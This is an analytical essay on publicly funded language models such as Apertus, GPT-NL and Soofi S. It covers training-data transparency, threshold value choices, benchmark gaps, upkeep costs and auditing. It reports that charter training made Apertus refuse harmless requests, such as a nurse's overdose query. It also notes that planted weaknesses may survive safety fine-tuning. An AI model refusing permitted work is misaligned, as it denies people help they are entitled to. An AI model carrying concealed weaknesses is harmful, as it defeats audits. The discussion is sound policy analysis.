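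Publishing the training data helps when people already suspect a specific problem. Once users noticed the Taiwanese model's answers, the source of its training data explained them. But the users found the problem by talking to the model, not by reading the data. State media would also be easier to find in a dataset than a few hundred deliberately disguised documents.

Publication also can't rule out false records because, as Zingg and colleagues argue, users of large models can't yet confirm that the published material produced the weights. The reply is therefore stronger against a government that steers the model openly or carelessly than against one willing to publish false records.

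People also have to be able to act on what they find in an open model. If Apertus favoured one side in a referendum, a Swiss newspaper could report it, and a university or company could retrain the model under a different charter and offer it as an alternative. In a country where journalists can't publish such a finding, an open dataset would do much less to restrain the government.

### Values in a narrow model

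In a model that predicts hospital readmissions, the values lie in what it predicts, how high a risk has to be before someone acts, and which mistakes its developers treat as worse. The model doesn't express views on referendums, and it doesn't need an article on respectful communication.

A model can do great harm by accurately predicting the wrong target. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future medical costs, as its developers intended, but costs were a poor stand-in for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised their share of the patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

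Thresholds contain value judgements that people can calculate. Suppose a nurse phones every patient whose risk of readmission is above some level. Let F be the cost of an unnecessary call and M the cost of missing a patient who needed one. If p is the patient's risk, calling is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the right threshold is:

t = F / (F + M)

A hospital that phones patients whose predicted risk is above 20% is acting as if missing a patient were four times as bad as making an unnecessary call. At a threshold of 5%, missing a patient is treated as 19 times as bad. The staff who set the threshold may never have thought about these ratios. They may have set it to produce as many calls as one nurse could make in a day, in which case the weight given to a missed patient was a result of the budget.

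Developers also have to decide how to divide mistakes between groups, as Amsterdam did when it chose a fairness measure for Smart Check. All these choices would fit on one page, and patients could debate them without knowing how the model works. An auditor could check most of them against the code and the record of outcomes, without using a language model as a judge. The hospital would still have to decide whether patients may change the choices or only comment on them.

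## What public models give up in capability, and who pays for upkeep

Public language models mostly trail the best open-weight models from companies, which trail the best closed models by a few months. If a public model is too weak for a hospital to use, patients gain little from having a say over it. Public models also need money after release to pay for fixing faults, updating the model and checking it again.

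### How large the gap is

No published comparison seems to cover Apertus 1.5, Prelude, Soofi S and the leading closed models together. For Apertus, the most useful scores come from Xu and colleagues, who gave their own model and its competitors the same tests. All the models answered without a long stretch of reasoning first. OLMo is as open as Apertus, while the developers of the last three models in the table publish the weights but not the training data. Scores are percentages.

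| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.9 |
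| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 77.8 |

Apertus follows instructions about as well as the others. On the science questions it scores only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and three foreign models do better on questions about Switzerland. Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, is the same size as the larger Apertus and scored higher on 17 of the 19 tests in the full comparison, so Apertus had not caught up nearly two years later.

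The smaller Apertus does better for its size. It beat Qwen3.5 9B on all three instruction-following tests, but it solved 41.2% of the problems on a mathematics test, while Qwen solved 71.4%.

On OpenEuroLLM's own German tests, Prelude scored higher on average than Apertus 8B, EuroLLM and Llama 3.1 8B, but clearly lower than Qwen3.5 9B. Across many languages, Prelude and Qwen scored about the same. The consortium warns that it did not specifically check the German tests for overlap with the training data. That kind of overlap inflated one of Soofi S's scores.

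Droste and colleagues found that Soofi S outperformed Apertus 70B and OLMo 3 32B in both English and German, and performed about as well as conventional models with 14 to 27 billion weights. They tested it in July 2026, before Apertus 1.5 came out.

Companies' open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and three other leading closed models had 53. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi 93 days behind the closed frontier as of 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January at four months. The true gap may be larger, because developers can tune their models to public tests, sometimes without meaning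 to. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

A hospital can run Qwen or Gemma in its own building just as it can run Apertus, so it can keep patients' notes away from outside companies without accepting a weaker model. It gives up capability only if it also wants published training data or a public body in charge of the model.

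### Where the gap comes from

Computing power is the usual explanation, but it explains the differences between public models poorly. Multiplying the weights a model uses per token by its training tokens gives a rough comparison. Soofi S is a "mixture of experts", which means that it sends each token through only a small part of the network, about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion weights:

Apertus 70B: 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 1,050 × 10²¹

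Soofi S: 3.2 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 86 × 10²¹

The first Apertus 70B took about 12 times as much computing as Soofi S, but Soofi S scored higher in tests by its own developers. Those tests favour Soofi S because they cover only the two languages it specialises in, while Apertus learned from text in 1,811 languages. Still, a public developer can gain a lot from an efficient design and a narrower choice of languages.

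Apertus's scores also reflect its choice of languages. Before post-training (all the stages after pretraining), Apertus 1.5 70B averaged 52.3% on a group of multilingual tests, close to Qwen3.5 27B's 53.6% and well above OLMo's 46.4%. On factual knowledge, it averaged 47.3%, against 67.7% for Qwen and 51.5% for OLMo. The Swiss team partly achieved its aim of serving people whose languages other developers neglect, and that decision accounts for part of the capability gap.

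Post-training accounts for much of Apertus 1.5's weakness in mathematics. As base models, the small versions of Apertus 1.5 and OLMo 3 are about equally good at reasoning, mathematics and code, with averages of 53.1% and 54.8%. Xu and colleagues then gave the finished models problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and let them reason at length. Apertus solved 22.9% of the 2024 problems and OLMo solved 74.2%. The larger Apertus solved 27.9%. OLMo's base model was already better at the harder mathematics, so post-training may not explain all of the difference. OLMo's developers also publish their data and recipes, so openness can't explain Apertus's lower scores.

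Reinforcement learning and preference training raised Apertus 1.5 70B's average score from 52.2% to 61.2% on the tests the team used to guide its work, but only from 53.2% to 56.4% on tests the team had set aside. The two sets of tests cover different skills, but a hospital should probably expect a gain closer to the second, 3.2 points, on tasks the developers never measured.

The last stage, which trains the smaller model to follow the Swiss charter, raised its score for following the charter from 56.8% to 66.7% and slightly lowered its average on the set-aside tests, from 52.6% to 51.7%. Excessive caution is a more practical drawback. As preference and charter training went on, both Apertus models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a painkiller is fatal when the nurse is asking because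 a patient has just taken too much.

The capability lost by leaving out text for legal reasons is harder to isolate. A clean test would train the same model twice, with and without the excluded text, which would double the most expensive step. EPFL's work on MeditronFO could not isolate this loss because the starting models differed in far more than their legal restrictions. Good proprietary data tends to improve models, so excluding it probably does reduce capability, but nobody can yet say by how much for Apertus or GPT-NL.

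Public teams are also small. About 25 people across several organisations built GPT-NL, and the reports on Apertus 1.5 and Soofi S list core teams of 23 and 11. The Soofi team saved effort by using a design that Nvidia had published and training software that already supported it. A small team that designs everything itself has less time for post-training and for answering an auditor's questions.

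### What €13.5 million bought in the Netherlands

GPT-NL's public budget is €13.5 million, roughly a quarter of the lower estimate for a single training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. In February 2026 the project reported that GPT-NL beat older models "such as GPT-3" at summarising text, according to Computer Weekly. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The result is respectable for the budget, but it provides little evidence about whether a hospital should prefer GPT-NL to a model from 2026.

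The GPT-NL team is not trying to build a frontier model. In April, product manager Saskia Lensink presented "good enough" as a deliberate strategy, according to IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* (2026). She said the model summarises well and can answer questions well when given the relevant documents, but still needs work on simplifying text and can struggle without clear input.

Five organisations began trials with a test version of GPT-NL in late February, and the project planned to have ten by spring. The Dutch interior ministry pays for three of the trials, and the other two participants, TNO and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, are among the model's owners. The five trials are therefore not evidence that an independent customer would choose the model.

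One trial involves Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 Dutch municipalities use and that handled almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another compares GPT-NL with the commercial model behind HIP, a tool that helps civil servants write letters in plain language. HIP is a hard test because simplifying text is the task Lensink said needed more work. The trials were due to last three to six months, so the first should have ended by about August. Neither TNO nor the ministry appears to have published how GPT-NL compared with the models it might replace.

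TNO's own policy is to use commercial AI tools except for sensitive data, which suggests that it expects GPT-NL to beat them more often on confidentiality than on quality.

GPT-NL has to recover its running costs from users, so its upkeep depends on its popularity. Suppose ten people look after the model at a cost of €1.5 million a year. With 100 customers, each has to pay €15,000 a year, but with ten, each has to pay €150,000. If a few customers leave for a better model, the price rises for the rest, and some of them may leave too. Lokke Moerel, GPT-NL's legal adviser, calls the project a startup "in some ways" and says the real challenge is making it last.

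### Why upkeep affects verification

An audit covers one version of a model. Suppose a hospital finds that its model omits drug allergies when it summarizes notes a doctor has dictated. The hospital could add a program that checks every summary against the allergy list, but this would not protect patients at other hospitals that use the same model. The developer could fine-tune the model on corrected examples, which might be enough for an ordinary mistake like this one.

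Deliberate attacks are harder to deal with. Zingg and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model for safety, or training it to forget dangerous information, does not reliably remove a weakness. They think a dependable repair would probably require retraining, which few public budgets allow. Making the new training run exactly repeatable, so that outsiders can check it, would cost still more.

Any repair leaves the hospital with a different model, and the update to Apertus shows why an old audit can't simply carry over. The team trained the existing 70B model on another two trillion tokens, about an eighth of the original number. Most scores rose, but the base version of the smaller model, which received four trillion additional tokens, fell from 32.1% to 17.6% on SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. A model that writes discharge summaries also has to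 detect when the notes don't contain an answer, so a hospital would want to repeat its checks before switching.

Old copies of a model remain in use after its developers fix it. As a small step to deal with this, the Apertus team requires anyone who downloads version 1.5 from its official page to accept a usage policy, and can then notify them of updates. But the licence lets people pass the model on, so some users will never receive the notices, and the team can't make anyone install the new version.

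Supporters of public models can fairly reply that a frozen version is easier to certify than a service that changes without notice. Unlike a customer of a closed service, a hospital with its own copy of Apertus can test it for three months and know that the same file will still be running a year later. About a year passed between the first release of Apertus and version 1.5, which would have given an auditor time to finish.

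A frozen model's knowledge also goes out of date. Prelude's ends in late 2025, for example, so a hospital would need to supply newer drug warnings with each request. Whoever runs the model also needs to repair the software around it promptly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. A small hospital that runs its own server may find keeping up with repairs harder than testing the model.

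### Singapore's change of base model

A public developer can gain by giving up its own pretraining. AI Singapore, for example, now builds SEA-LION by further training models from companies such as Google and Alibaba on Southeast Asian languages, rather than training it from scratch.

This lets a small team start with a model that can already reason and write code, and spend its money on what the original developer neglected. For example, birgermoell's *Qwen3.5-9B-EU-SFT*, a model page from OpenEuroLLM's post-training work, reports that fine-tuning Qwen3.5 on instructions in European languages raised its accuracy on a set of European tests from 59.3% to 68.1%. The OpenEuroLLM consortium trains its own base model from scratch but has also experimented with this Chinese one.

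A public developer that adapts a company's model gives up control over most of the training data. AI Singapore can publish every text it adds, but Google and Alibaba have not published the data they first trained their models on. Nobody in Singapore can search that data for test questions, trace an answer about a territorial dispute to its source, or remove a text and retrain. Adapting a company's model also makes the next version depend on what the company releases.

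Basing a future SEA-LION on Apertus, as planned, would recover much of this openness without the cost of pretraining, but it would probably reduce capability. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 66.5% on a multilingual knowledge test, against 83.0% for Qwen3.5 27B and 84.7% for Gemma 4 31B. A ministry might accept the lower score in a model that answers citizens' questions about politics, where the source of the training text matters a great deal, but not in one that writes software.

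### Other ways to spend the money

European governments could pool their money. Tan and colleagues list earlier national models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, and conclude that spreading public computing across so many projects left none with enough to build a frontier model. Tarkowski and Sieker want the EU to fund a shared family of models. They worry that otherwise the EU's plan to spend more than €1 billion on introducing AI across industries will mostly subsidise private firms.

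OpenEuroLLM is a partial test of pooling. OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported in March that it had secured time on four major European supercomputers but would need more. Prelude is its first official model, and a version with 32 billion weights is at an early stage. Prelude's results suggest that pooling can produce a strong small model, but they don't yet show that it can close the gap with the best open-weight models. A hospital in one country would also have less influence over a shared model than over a national one.

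Governments could also pay to run models instead of training them. Tan and colleagues want public funding for this as well as for post-training, because many people can't run published weights themselves. A public service could offer Apertus alongside Kimi or Qwen, so users could have a capable model on a publicly controlled service. It would also collect fault reports that otherwise stay scattered among users. Users would again have to trust the operator to run the version it claims, though a public operator could let auditors compare the installed file with the published one.

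Building on open American datasets is cheaper still, and European projects already do it. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude partly on collections from Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI, and Soofi S also relies heavily on Nvidia's data. No government can take back a dataset that thousands of people have copied, but the dataset's developers may stop updating it. Anyone who uses it also inherits their choices about what to filter out and which models to use for rewriting text.

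### Auditing a model that few people use

People do rely on some public models. Besides the translation service in Ticino, one example is Bajour, a news outlet in Basel that uses Apertus to prepare local political news, according to EPFL's release announcement. Its journalists also use an Apertus-based tool to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. The canton and Bajour run the model themselves on tasks where staff can compare the output with the original text, so mistakes are fairly easy to catch. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

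These are good uses, but they involve far fewer people than the commercial tools in hospitals and offices. A thorough audit of a model that few people use protects few people. Suppose that a public model and a vendor's tool each have one serious fault. The number of patients an audit can be expected to protect is roughly:

patients affected × chance that the audit finds the fault × chance that the developer fixes it

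If a fault in the public model affects 10,000 patients, a thorough audit might have an 80% chance of finding it and, once found, a 90% chance of getting it fixed, so the audit would help 7,200 patients on average. If a fault in the vendor's tool affects a million patients, a limited audit with a 20% chance of finding it and a 50% chance of getting it fixed would help 100,000 on average. The public model's fault would have to affect about 139,000 patients for its audit to help as many.

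The numbers are invented, and the result reverses if the vendor refuses to let auditors in or ignores what they find. An audit of an open model can also produce tests that others reuse. For instance, a team with access to the training data might discover that dictated notes cause a model to omit allergies, then publish a test that any hospital can run on its vendor's tool. Such tests are a reason to fund a few thoroughly open models even if hardly any hospital adopts them, but a weaker reason to build one for every country. A health ministry that can fund only one project would probably protect more patients by auditing the tools its hospitals already use.
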